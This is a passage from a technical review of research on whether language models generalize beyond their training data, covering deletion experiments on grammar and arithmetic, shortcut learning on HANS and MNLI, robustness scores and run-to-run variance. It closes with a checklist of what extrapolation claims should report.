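Linguists distinguish direct evidence for a rule (sentences that show the rule at work) from indirect evidence (other sentences that make the rule more plausible). For example, the choice between "is" and "are" depends on the subject of the main clause, not on the first noun. For a model, sentences that show this are indirect evidence that question formation depends on clause structure too.

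*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports experiments with models trained without direct evidence for a given grammatical construction. Across a wide range of constructions, the models generally lost little accuracy on the one they were missing, even though they were small and trained on relatively little text. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads words in sequence, generalized as well as transformers, the type that includes BERT, although transformers were better at predicting text. The thesis concludes that memorizing the training data can't fully explain the models' success.

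Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, found a similar pattern with text closer to what children hear. They trained transformers on 10 to 50 million words, mostly transcribed speech, after removing the direct evidence for four rules. For comparison, they put the direct evidence back at its natural rate, about 0.2% of sentences for question formation and 0.07% for reflexive pronouns. The table gives the percentage of correct choices with 50 million words, where guessing would score 50%.

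| Rule | Correct and incorrect sentence | Evidence removed | Evidence restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Will the man who did read the book leave? / Did the man who read the book will leave? | 53.8 | 54.1 |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy said the girl likes herself / himself | 65.1 | 62.1 |
| Limits on question words | What did Ruth who helped the girl like? / What did Ruth who helped like the girl? | 72.2 | 76.2 |
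| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? / Who do you wanna laugh? | 84.9 | 75.2 |

The models did better than chance on all four rules without direct evidence, and restoring it did not consistently help. But on question formation they barely beat chance either way, so that result is a poor test of what direct evidence contributes. GPT-2, which has the same architecture but was trained on 40GB of unfiltered text, got 78.7% of the question pairs right.

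Dai, Zhou and colleagues (*Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, 2026) tried to find the sentences that models learn from when direct evidence is missing. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training sentence counted slightly more or less. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they ranked about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by their influence on the model's preference for correct sentences. They set aside the direct evidence, deleted the 60,000 most influential sentences from the rest, and retrained the model.

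Deleting the indirect evidence for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it more than deleting 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss appeared for all 15 phenomena in all five models tested and ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Accuracy on the other phenomena fell by a median of only 0.3 points, so the deleted sentences weren't just generally useful. They often contained part of the grammatical structure in question, and shared vocabulary explained little of their influence.

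The models became less accurate in these tests even though the corpus still contained direct examples of the rule. For the five phenomena with enough direct evidence to compare, deleting 60,000 direct examples reduced accuracy less than deleting 60,000 indirect ones. However, the largest losses were mostly on phenomena that the models had not learned well in the first place.

If a model still succeeds after researchers remove every exact example of a pattern, it has extrapolated by Tu and colleagues' definition, but it may have learned from thousands of closely related sentences. Their deletion from MNLI had the opposite problem, because most of the 25,000 pairs they removed were related to the pattern in HANS but weren't examples of it.

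### Removal from larger corpora

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found in *Under the Influence* that removing direct evidence had a much larger effect. They trained GPT-2-style models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and chose phenomena that seemed to depend on specific examples. One is that words such as "anymore" normally need a negation ("I'm not playing anymore"), and another is the order of words after a question word ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"). The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

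| Tokens of training text | "Anymore" and similar, full text | Evidence removed | Question words, full text | Evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 34.0 | 18.0 | 21.8 | 12.6 |
| 130 million | 41.0 | 26.0 | 22.0 | 19.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 73.0 | 46.0 | 39.3 | 27.8 |
| 5.6 billion | 86.0 | 54.0 | 58.7 | 44.5 |

For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, removing the direct evidence lowered accuracy on "anymore" and similar words by 32 points, to near chance. Accuracy on reflexive pronouns also fell to about chance or below with the two largest corpora. The exception was a rule about sentences such as "There are few cars". The models learned it easily, but Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some examples of it.

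The "anymore" result is the clearest case of a model that had learned a rule well and failed without direct evidence. The question-word result is weaker, because even the models trained on full text scored below 50% unless they used the largest corpus. The scoring method may partly explain the scores far below 50%. It compares the total probability of each sentence, which tends to favour shorter ones, and the correct "anymore" sentence has an extra word. Each result comes from a single training run, and the "anymore" test has only 100 pairs.

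The results may differ from those of the studies with smaller corpora partly because of the choice of phenomena and partly because of scale. If a small model has hardly learned a rule, removing the direct evidence for it can lower accuracy only slightly. A model trained on more text can learn the rule from direct examples, so its accuracy falls further without them. Accuracy without direct evidence also rose with the amount of text, so the larger drop does not show that larger models extrapolate less.

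Sindlinger and colleagues also removed sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as a country and its capital, and sentences that mention only one part, if that part was fairly rare. For a model trained on Wikipedia, accuracy on the facts that the corpus had supported fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The remaining accuracy doesn't necessarily show extrapolation, because the test offered a fixed list of answers. Removing "Warsaw" from the text could lead the model to choose "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic just by making "Warsaw" a less likely answer.

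Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which indirect evidence also failed. Oba and colleagues added invented words to the training text. Models learned that an invented word goes with "herself" when the word came directly before "loves herself", but not when "helping the child" came between them. How far models can generalize beyond direct evidence therefore seems to vary greatly from one pattern to another.

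### Arithmetic problems of controlled depth

Removing every trace of a rule from natural text is hard. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating all their training text. They trained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems and measured difficulty by the number of operations required. In one part of a typical problem, a city has 3 public high schools, as many elementary schools as high schools, and 2 medical schools. The model writes out the steps to the total, 3 + 3 = 6 and 6 + 2 = 8. The same calculation can appear in a story about a zoo, a school system or a film festival.

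In the main experiment, the models first pre-trained on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations and their worked solutions. They then trained on about 200,000 problems with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a problem and training makes the successful ones more likely. In the final test, a solution counted as correct only if every step and the answer were right. The main measure was pass@128, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 128 attempts.

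After pre-training, the models solved nearly all the problems with 2 to 10 operations within 128 attempts, some with 11 to 14, and almost none with 15 to 20. The effect of reinforcement learning depended on which problems they practised on:

- Problems within the pre-training range made the first attempt more reliable but did not raise pass@128 on that range.
- Problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both on that range and on problems with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues report gains of up to 42%.
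- Problems with 17 to 20 operations taught the models little, presumably because they almost never produced a correct solution to learn from.

The models further trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations also solved problems longer than any in either stage of training. This is extrapolation in depth, and the pre-training text can't have contained the answers. The individual steps were not new, though, since every problem uses the same four arithmetic operations.

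Zhang and colleagues then kept the reinforcement learning at 11 to 14 operations and changed the share of hard problems in pre-training, meaning those near the top of the pre-training range. A larger share improved results both before and after reinforcement learning. But the gain from reinforcement learning was largest when 20% of the pre-training problems were hard, at more than 22 points of pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Models that saw very few hard problems had too little to build on, while those that saw many were already good enough that they had less to gain.

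This experiment doesn't establish a minimum share of hard problems. The paper defines hard problems in one place as having 7 to 10 operations and in another as having 8 to 10. Its list of training mixtures includes hard shares from 0.1% to 50%, but the caption to a graph of the same experiment mentions 0% and 100%. One listed mixture includes a few problems with up to 20 operations, which may be a typo. These details affect the exact percentages, but not the finding that partial exposure left the most room for reinforcement learning.

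### How much exposure a new setting needs

A second set of experiments tested whether models could apply skills learned on one kind of story to another. In pre-training, the models saw zoo problems of every length up to 20 operations but few or no school problems. In most of these experiments, the school problems had only two operations. The table shows how the models did on school problems after reinforcement learning.

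| School problems in pre-training | School problems in reinforcement learning | Result on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| None, or 0.1% with two operations | 50% | No useful transfer |
| 1% with two operations | 50% | Transfer even to 20 operations |
| 1% with two operations | 0–1% | Little transfer |
| 1% with two operations | 10% | pass@128 up by more than 76 points |
| 0.1% with 2 to 20 operations | None | Substantial transfer |

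When the second stage had equal numbers of zoo and school problems, the models needed some exposure to school problems in pre-training. With only the simplest school problems, 0.1% was too little and 1% was enough. In the last row, where the few school problems covered all lengths, 0.1% was enough for substantial transfer, even though the models trained only on zoo problems afterwards. The exposure a model needs therefore depends on what the examples contain as well as how many there are.

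Even these small percentages can correspond to many examples. If they refer to tokens, 0.1% of the pre-training text is 10 million tokens. A problem with its solution has at most 2,048 tokens, so this is at least about 4,900 problems, many times the few hundred minority examples in MNLI that Tu and colleagues discussed. The comparison is loose, because the MNLI examples were used to fine-tune a model that had already learned English.

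The need for prior exposure may also come partly from how reinforcement learning works. A model that never solves a school problem has no successful attempts to learn from, however many problems it practises on. In ordinary fine-tuning, every example includes the right answer. A model could therefore fail to learn an entirely new pattern through reinforcement learning but learn it from a few labelled examples.

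Zhang and colleagues tested one remedy, mid-training, which continues pre-training on a narrower range of problems before reinforcement learning. They used mainly problems with 11 to 14 operations and kept the total computing budget fixed. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better than reinforcement learning alone. Spending most of the budget on reinforcement learning worked best for these harder problems, but some mid-training still helped.

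The experiments show that success on a new pattern can depend on a small part of the pre-training data, but their setup differs greatly from that of BERT on MNLI. The pre-training text here consisted entirely of the task itself, with solutions, whereas BERT's contained no inference labels. The models also had no competing shortcut like the one in MNLI, where two rules fit the training data equally well. They had to build longer solutions from known steps.

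### Borrowing length from a related task

Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, found that a model can handle longer inputs on one task if it has trained on longer inputs for a related task. Their main example is addition with the digits reversed, so that the model starts with the ones digit. To add 27 and 15, it adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1, then adds 2, 1 and the carried 1 to get 4. Small transformers trained from scratch on numbers of up to 16 digits failed on longer numbers.

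Cai and colleagues then trained the models on two further tasks at the same time, with numbers of up to 32 digits. One was to add each pair of digits ignoring carries, which gives 2 and 3 for 27 and 15. The other was to mark where a carry occurs. The models could now often add numbers well beyond 16 digits, although no full addition in training had been that long. Training alongside longer subtraction problems also worked, and the same effect appeared in tasks with mazes and strings of letters.

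The models did not improve at adding longer numbers when the second task was only to copy the first number, so longer inputs alone were not enough. The longer of the two lengths also could not be much more than twice the shorter. Even then, results varied widely between runs that differed only in their starting weights, so this kind of extrapolation was possible but unreliable.

The same group took versions of SmolLM-360M, a language model pre-trained on ordinary text and code, from successive stages of pre-training and fine-tuned them on addition and maze problems. Versions with more pre-training handled longer problems after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model could do almost no reversed addition, and the symbols for the maze positions were new to it, so it can't have memorized these tasks in that form. But nobody removed related material from its pre-training text, so it may have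 learned useful procedures from code or ordinary arithmetic. That possibility is consistent with the grammar experiments, where models often learned a pattern from sentences that only partly resembled it.

### A theory of extrapolation beyond the training text

Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, tried to formalize extrapolation by language models. They call a class of models extrapolable if it can make reliable predictions for word sequences outside the support of the training text, which is the set of sequences that occur in that text. Changing a single word in a sentence can be enough to put it outside the support. This is stricter than the definition of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, which depends on whether the training source could reasonably have produced an input.

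An ordinary language model predicts the next word from the exact words before it. Cen and colleagues first alter those words slightly at random, mainly by inserting synonyms, and have the model predict from the altered version. If x is the original text, x̃ an altered version and y the next word, training maximizes the average of

log P(y | x̃)

over many random alterations of x. The model makes a random alteration when generating text too, which distinguishes the method from the usual practice of adding altered examples to the training data.

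They prove that if the original class of models extrapolates perfectly, the altered class does too. If the original class extrapolates imperfectly, the alterations can improve it. Even when the original class extrapolates poorly, well-chosen alterations can in principle make the new class extrapolate perfectly. In their experiments, the method improved predictions on text outside the training support. *Learning Perturbations to Extrapolate Your LLM* (Cen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) develops a version that learns the alterations from data.

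The theory assumes that new text is close to some of the training text, meaning that small alterations can turn one into the other. This is reasonable for synonyms but risky for the sentences in HANS. Cen and colleagues suggest Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences differ, as one measure of closeness. "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" differ in only two of five positions but mean different things. Cen and colleagues also mention swapping words, which would turn one sentence into the other. A model that treated the two sentences as close would be more likely to follow the word-overlap shortcut.

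The theorems show that a model can extrapolate if the alterations reflect which changes matter. They do not show that ordinary pre-training teaches a model which changes matter. The experiments on HANS are meant to test whether it does.

### From small models to large ones

The controlled studies use models far smaller than current ones, and only the companies that build the largest models know exactly what text those models were trained on. Still, Zhang and colleagues suggest that their results explain a disagreement about what reinforcement learning adds to language models. Some studies found that it did not raise pass@128 on standard mathematics and coding tasks, which pre-training already covers well. Others found large gains on artificial tasks that pre-training hardly covers. Both findings match the arithmetic experiments, where reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only on problems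 beyond the pre-training range.

The earlier studies did not control the pre-training text, so this explanation depends on a judgement about how well pre-training covered each kind of task. A stronger test would be to give the same later training to large models that differ only in their pre-training text, as Zhang and colleagues did with 100-million-parameter models.

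## What a robustness score can show

Outsiders can rarely control a large model's pre-training text, so most claims that a model is robust rest on a test-set score. Tu and colleagues set out to explain one such finding. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained models on one kind of text, tested them on another, and found that pre-trained transformers usually lost less accuracy than older models.

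### A change of source in seven datasets

Hendrycks and colleagues split some datasets by topic, such as Yelp restaurant reviews by type of food. They paired other datasets that share a task, such as SST-2 (short film reviews by critics) and IMDb (full-length reviews by the public). The older models were a word-counting model and several networks built on word2vec or GloVe, which are ready-made vectors for single words.

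In the table, the first number in each cell is the score on the same kind of text as the training data, and the second is the score on the new kind. For reviews, the score is accuracy. For sentence similarity, it is 100 times the correlation with human ratings.

| Training text → new text | LSTM with word2vec | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDb | 87.5 → 78.0 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
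| IMDb → SST-2 | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| Image captions → video captions | 75.7 → 38.3 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| Headlines → sentences from news | 66.2 → −1.9 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| American → Chinese restaurants | 88.0 → 87.2 | 90.8 → 91.0 | 93.0 → 90.8 |

The pre-trained models performed much better under most of these changes, and their higher starting accuracy only partly explains the difference. An LSTM with GloVe vectors scored 91.3% on IMDb, about the same as BERT-base, but only 79.9% on SST-2. The older network that did best on SST-2 scored 91.0% on IMDb and 83.0% on SST-2. BERT-base therefore had an advantage of roughly 4 to 8 points that in-distribution accuracy doesn't explain, which is the kind of gain effective robustness measures.

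The restaurant reviews are an exception. RoBERTa-large lost 2.2 points there and the LSTM with GloVe vectors gained 0.4, but RoBERTa still scored higher.

The comparison with older models covers fewer than seven datasets, because Hendrycks and colleagues report only pre-trained models for MNLI and only BERT-base for Amazon reviews. The older models also had some pre-training. GloVe's word vectors came from about 840 billion tokens of text, while BERT trained on roughly 3 billion. The results therefore show that pre-training a whole network helps more than pre-training word vectors, and that the amount of text can't fully explain the difference.

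The changes also differ in how new the test inputs are. A review of a Chinese restaurant could almost have appeared among reviews of American ones, so this shift is close to in-support, and pre-training did not reduce the drop. Full-length reviews are much longer than anything in SST-2, so that shift is mostly out-of-support, and pre-training helped a lot. Both results fit Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule.

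MNLI is harder to classify. After training on pairs based on telephone conversations, BERT-base scored 81.4% on other pairs of that kind, 82.3% on pairs based on letters and 80.8% on pairs based on face-to-face conversations. The style of the premises changes, but crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in the same way for every genre. The overlap shortcut probably works about as well on letters as on telephone calls, so a model that relied on it would also keep its accuracy. It therefore seems doubtful that MNLI fits Hendrycks and colleagues' suggestion that out-of-distribution examples are unlikely to contain the same misleading patterns as the training data.

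They also counted as robustness a model's ability to recognize unfamiliar text by being less confident about it. They set a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar texts and measured how many ordinary film reviews it flagged by mistake. BERT-base flagged 33%, RoBERTa-large 43%, and the best older model 63%. On another measure, the chance that a model is less confident about an unfamiliar text than a familiar one, RoBERTa-large was slightly ahead of BERT-base (88.7% against 88.1%), so which of the two is more robust depends on the measure.

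### Wrong labels in the training data

Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, reached the opposite conclusion with the same kinds of models. They randomly flipped a share of the positive and negative training labels in SST-2 and IMDb and left the evaluation labels unchanged. The table gives accuracy for some of their ten models.

| Model | No labels flipped | 30% flipped |
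|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 94.9 | 88.7 |
| BERT-large | 93.7 | 88.0 |
| BERT-base | 91.4 | 80.4 |
| Convolutional network with GloVe | 90.8 | 72.9 |
| LSTM with word2vec | 86.3 | 82.9 |
| Word counts | 85.6 | 64.7 |
| Sum of word2vec vectors | 80.8 | 80.5 |

The transformers lost more accuracy than the LSTM but less than the convolutional network or the word counts. The paper's summary overstates their loss by reporting a fall from 94.25% to 80.39%, because the first figure is the average of the two large transformers and the second is BERT-base alone. Averaging all three models for both figures gives a fall from 93.3% to 85.7%, or about 8 points instead of 14.

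Mishra and colleagues rank models by how many labels it takes to change accuracy by one point:

robustness = average of (change in share of flipped labels / change in accuracy).

The sum of word2vec vectors ranked first for robustness because its accuracy hardly changed, although it was the least accurate of the ten models on clean data. A model that guessed at random would score even higher, since its accuracy wouldn't change at all. With 30% of the labels wrong, the two large transformers were still the most accurate, so someone choosing a model for noisy data would probably prefer them.

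Random label errors are a different problem from shortcuts because they follow no pattern. A network that learns a lot from a few exceptions might also learn from exceptions that are mistakes. But the errors hurt the convolutional network and the word counts more than BERT, so this weakness does not come from pre-training. The result also makes an earlier one look odder. Korakakis and colleagues found that mislabelling 5% of MNLI lowered BERT-base's score by 43 points, while mislabelling 30% of the data here lowered it by 11, though on an easier task.

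### One hundred runs of BERT

Even with a fixed test and measure, we may learn little about a model from one run. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times from the same pre-trained weights, changing only the output layer's random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on MNLI's development set stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs.

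On HANS, the runs differed widely. The table covers eleven of the fifteen sentence types where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| Sentence type | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| Prepositional phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" → "The doctors saw the manager") | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| Relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 |
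| Conjunction | 12 | 72 | 45 |
| Passive | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Phrase after the subject ("The managers near the scientist shouted" → "The scientist shouted") | 0 | 35 | 12 |
| Relative clause after the subject | 0 | 23 | 7 |
| Clause after "unless" or "if" | 14 | 70 | 41 |
| Main clause of a sentence with "unless" or "if" | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Clause after a verb such as "said" | 2 | 42 | 17 |
| One side of an "or" | 0 | 3 | 0 |

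BERT's 0% score on subject-object swaps in 2019 was one result from this range. Another run of the same program might have got two-thirds of them right, which would have given readers a different idea of what BERT can do. Only the failures on passives, main clauses and "or" look like stable properties of BERT-base trained this way.

An overall HANS score hides most of this variation. The mean scores for the three parts of HANS were 96%, 99% and 99% on the half where the shortcut works, and 28%, 5% and 13% on the other half. Together they average about 57%, which is slightly better than guessing, although the average was 98% on one half and 15% on the other. The lexical-overlap non-entailments are only a sixth of HANS, so the 50-point gap between the worst run (5%) and the best (55%) changes the overall score by about 8 points.

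The spread also determines how many runs a fair comparison needs. On the lexical-overlap non-entailments, the standard deviation between runs was 12 points. Suppose two methods both vary this much, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of runs for each method is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (12 / difference)².

Detecting a difference of 20 points takes about 6 runs of each method, and detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 90. Most HANS studies used three to ten runs. Ravuru and Srivastava, for example, report 54.3% on these pairs for one version of their method, plus or minus 18.9 points over three runs. Their gain over ordinary fine-tuning, which scored 9.5%, is large enough to be convincing, but many smaller gains in this literature are not.

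Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the difference inside the networks. They took the ten runs out of the 100 that did best on the lexical-overlap non-entailments and the ten that did worst, joined the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, and tested the combination on MNLI. Joining them anywhere in the first three-quarters of the network barely reduced accuracy. Joining them later did reduce it, but only when one part came from a good run and the other from a bad one.

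The good and bad runs therefore seem to compute mostly the same information about a sentence but use it differently in their last few layers. This supports the view that BERT's failures on HANS reflect the rule it learned more than a lack of grammatical knowledge. The method needs only MNLI sentences, so it might reveal an unreliable run before anyone builds a challenge set. However, Brown and colleagues already knew which runs were good and did not try to sort them without that information.

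### HANS scores for larger models

Larger models do better on HANS, but many reports give only the overall score. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, given only instructions and not fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS. Its accuracy on the HANS non-entailments could be anywhere from 64% to 100%, depending on its accuracy on the entailments.

The same paper shows that a rise in the overall score can be misleading. When the prompt also included a text-based diagram of each sentence's meaning, GPT-4o's HANS score rose to 87% while its MNLI score fell to 75%. The researchers found that the diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences and made the model answer "non-entailment" more often, which raises its HANS score without improving its reasoning.

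Knowing how often a model gives each answer would solve much of this problem. The paper reports that BERT-base scored 52% on HANS and answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the pairs. Since the two labels are equally common, it must have got about 97% of the entailment pairs and 7% of the non-entailment pairs right.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the two halves separately in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MNLI.

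| Model and training | MNLI | HANS | Entailment | Non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 92.0 | 69.6 | 99.9 | 39.2 |
| Llama, with stated rules | 91.5 | 73.1 | 98.7 | 47.5 |
| Qwen, ordinary | 92.8 | 72.2 | 99.2 | 45.1 |
| Qwen, with stated rules | 92.9 | 74.7 | 99.0 | 50.3 |

Llama's ordinary scores have the same pattern as BERT's in 2019, but less extreme. RoBERTa-large got 56% of the non-entailments right with less than a twentieth of Llama's parameters, but it trained on all of MNLI. A small sample of MNLI contains very few minority examples. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) counted 241 full-overlap non-entailments among about 392,000 MNLI pairs, close to the 261 that McCoy and colleagues found and a third of Tu and colleagues' 727. At that rate, 10,000 random pairs would contain about six. The two studies also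 differ in other ways, such as Gao and colleagues' choice to train only a small set of added weights, but the result is what one would expect if even large models depend on such examples.

The "stated rules" in the table are a way to supply what the data leave out. Gao and colleagues put a sentence describing the right approach before each training example, and in a second copy a sentence describing a tempting wrong one. They then minimize

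L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋),

where L₀ is the error on the plain example, L₊ the error with the right description and L₋ the error with the wrong one. The constants λ and γ set how much the descriptions count. The test questions contain no descriptions.

The researchers also tried this on data with no counterexamples. Each of the 200 training examples gave two numbers, the first 2 below the answer and the second 2 above it, so "add 2 to the first" and "subtract 2 from the second" were both always right. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama followed the first rule on 65.3% of the test questions and the second on 34.7%. When training included a description of the first rule, it followed that rule 96.3% of the time, and when training included a description of the second, it followed the second every time. The model could learn either rule, but the examples alone did not indicate which one the researchers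 wanted. A low score after a deletion experiment could have the same explanation.

### Removing counterexamples from a larger model's data

Zhang and Pavlick came fairly close to repeating Tu and colleagues' deletion on a larger model. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MNLI, then trained it further on up to 73,080 pairs written by another copy of the model. In one version, they selected pairs so that only the entailments, and all of them, had full word overlap. Accuracy on the lexical-overlap non-entailments in HANS fell towards zero as this training continued.

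A model with 7 billion parameters can therefore adopt the shortcut almost completely, even if its earlier training included the minority examples in MNLI. But this test is harsher than deletion, because overlap alone separates entailments from everything else in the selected data. Only 1.6% of the entailments in MNLI have full overlap, so a model trained after the deletion still needs other rules for the rest.

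A closer replication would fine-tune a current model on MNLI twice, once without the 241 pairs and once without 241 random pairs. It would also add the data point missing from Tu and colleagues' graph.

### Shortcuts in post-training and prompts

Developers now rarely train a model only to classify sentence pairs. They adapt it to follow instructions, and it can learn shortcuts during that training too. Shuieh and colleagues compared three training methods on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of answers, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) on single answers marked as good or bad.

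In one study, researchers planted a misleading pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. In one dataset, only the correct answers to questions about a document contained an irrelevant date. In another, all the correct answers to arithmetic problems lay between 1 and 5. On several of the document tasks, supervised fine-tuning scored about 40–48%, while two other training methods scored 30–34%. On arithmetic, the other two methods scored higher than supervised fine-tuning, and accuracy sometimes rose slightly when the pattern appeared in 90% of the examples instead of 10%.

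These results concern learning from minority examples, because a tenth of the data still lacked the pattern in the more biased condition. The study trained one model for each combination of three sizes, nine datasets, three methods and two levels of bias, 162 in total. It did not repeat runs with other random seeds or include a training set without the pattern for comparison. Given the variation across the 100 runs of BERT, small differences between single runs are not very reliable.

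In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 factual statements, such as which country a city is in. Each subject area had its own sentence pattern, meaning a fixed sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, and the training data contained no counterexamples to this pairing. They then asked the model for the same facts using a pattern from a different area.

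| OLMo-2 size | Usual pattern | Usual pattern, key words replaced by opposites | Another area's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93 | 90 | 42 |
| 7 billion | 92 | 90 | 51 |
| 13 billion | 94 | 93 | 40 |

The models completed about half as many facts in an unfamiliar pattern as in a familiar one, and the largest did no better than the smallest. They also gave the original answer when key words had been replaced by their opposites, which suggests that the pattern affected their answers more than the words did. But the models may have relied on the pattern because Shaib and colleagues deliberately used vague wording, such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", which left few other clues to which fact to give.

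The effect varied more among models without this special training. On an inference task, moving to another area's pattern lowered OLMo-2-7B's score from 61% to 46%, but Llama 4 Maverick's only from 84% to 81%.

A model can also pick up a shortcut from examples in its prompt, without a change to its weights. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted two versions of GPT-3 with 16 examples whose labels fitted two rules equally well, then tested the models on 1,200 cases where the rules gave different labels. On sentence pairs from MNLI, the plain version tended to follow shallow features such as word overlap, while the version trained to follow instructions used entailment.

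The labels in these prompts were 0 and 1. Averaged over toxicity, inference and question-answering tasks, the version without instruction training followed the intended rule 39.5% of the time. Replacing the digits with meaningful words raised this by 11.9 points, almost as much as including examples that ruled out the wrong rule (12.9 points). BERT's new output layer contains no such information about what its labels mean. Si and colleagues note that the instruction-trained version may have succeeded simply because its training included similar tasks.

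### Familiar tests and new ones

Recent models may have seen the tests themselves. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, examined this with eight language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. They deleted all the nouns from inference pairs, which often leaves a person unable to answer, and measured how much of each model's accuracy above chance survived:

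R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance).

A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 70% on a task with three labels has an R of about 65. A high R is a bad sign here, because it means the model can answer without information it should need.

For most models, the robustness score depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every model that answered directly, including a fine-tuned RoBERTa, kept 36–72% of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, was the exception, keeping 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI in a small sample.

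Memorization is one possible reason, since MNLI is old and widely copied. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public pre-training text of an earlier OLMo model for 13-word sequences from the tests. They found matches for 21% of the MNLI premises but 72% of those in ANLI's first round, so the dataset with more matches had the lower R. Pairs whose premise was in the pre-training text lost about as much accuracy as other pairs.

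They then collected 368 new pairs based on Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some hypotheses imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known giveaways, such as "not" in contradictions. With nouns removed, all eight models kept more accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs (50–75%) than on the others (37–57%). With only nouns and verbs left, and so no words like "not", all seven models tested kept more accuracy on the pairs that avoided the giveaways. This is good evidence that the models use the giveaways, although most pairs had only one human check and the two styles also differed in length.

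With the sentences intact, the models correctly classified 93–98% of the pairs without giveaways. They can use a shortcut when one is available, but can also answer correctly without it. These giveaways are single words in the hypothesis, so the result does not show how the models would handle word overlap in HANS.

Newer tests can have the same weakness as MNLI. On *JustLogic* (2025), a test of deductive reasoning, a rule based only on word overlap scores 71.8%. *JustLogic* reports this and also scores every model on just the questions where the rule can't help. Those scores are more informative than overall accuracy.

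### What a claim of extrapolation should report

A claim that pre-training lets a model extrapolate to a pattern needs evidence that the pattern was missing from the training data and that the model didn't succeed by luck. Five things would let readers check such a claim.

1. The exact rule for recognizing the pattern, and the number of training examples that match it. The rule should specify how to treat capital letters, contractions and repeated words.
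2. A removal curve, which shows accuracy as more and more matching examples disappear from the training data. It needs a point where exactly the matching examples are gone, and random deletions of the same sizes for comparison. A second curve should also remove the examples that support the shortcut, so that the remaining data don't favour the wrong answer.
3. Several random seeds, with the spread between them. About six runs per condition are enough to detect a 20-point difference on HANS's most variable part, but not a 5-point one.
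4. Separate scores for the cases where the shortcut fails, broken down by sentence type. The scores on the other cases should stand beside them, since a model can gain on one half just by changing its usual answer.
5. A search of the pre-training text for the test items and for the pattern itself. If the text is secret, new test items can rule out memorized answers, but not familiarity with the pattern.

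This experiment takes little compute for a model of BERT's size. Testing five deletion sizes, each with a targeted and a random version and six seeds per version, takes 60 fine-tuning runs, plus six on the full data. At an hour or less per run, one processor could finish all 66 in under three days. A model with billions of parameters would need far more compute, but researchers could start with the full data and the single deletion that matters most.

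Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that pre-trained transformers generalize to out-of-distribution examples far better than earlier models. This conclusion is general, so their paper is a useful case to check.

| Item | In Hendrycks and colleagues' paper |
|---|---|
| Pattern and count | No specific pattern, so no count |
| Removal curve | None |
| Random seeds | One score per model and test, with no spread |
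| Cases where a shortcut fails | Not separated from the rest |
| Pre-training text | Amount and variety compared, but no search for test material |

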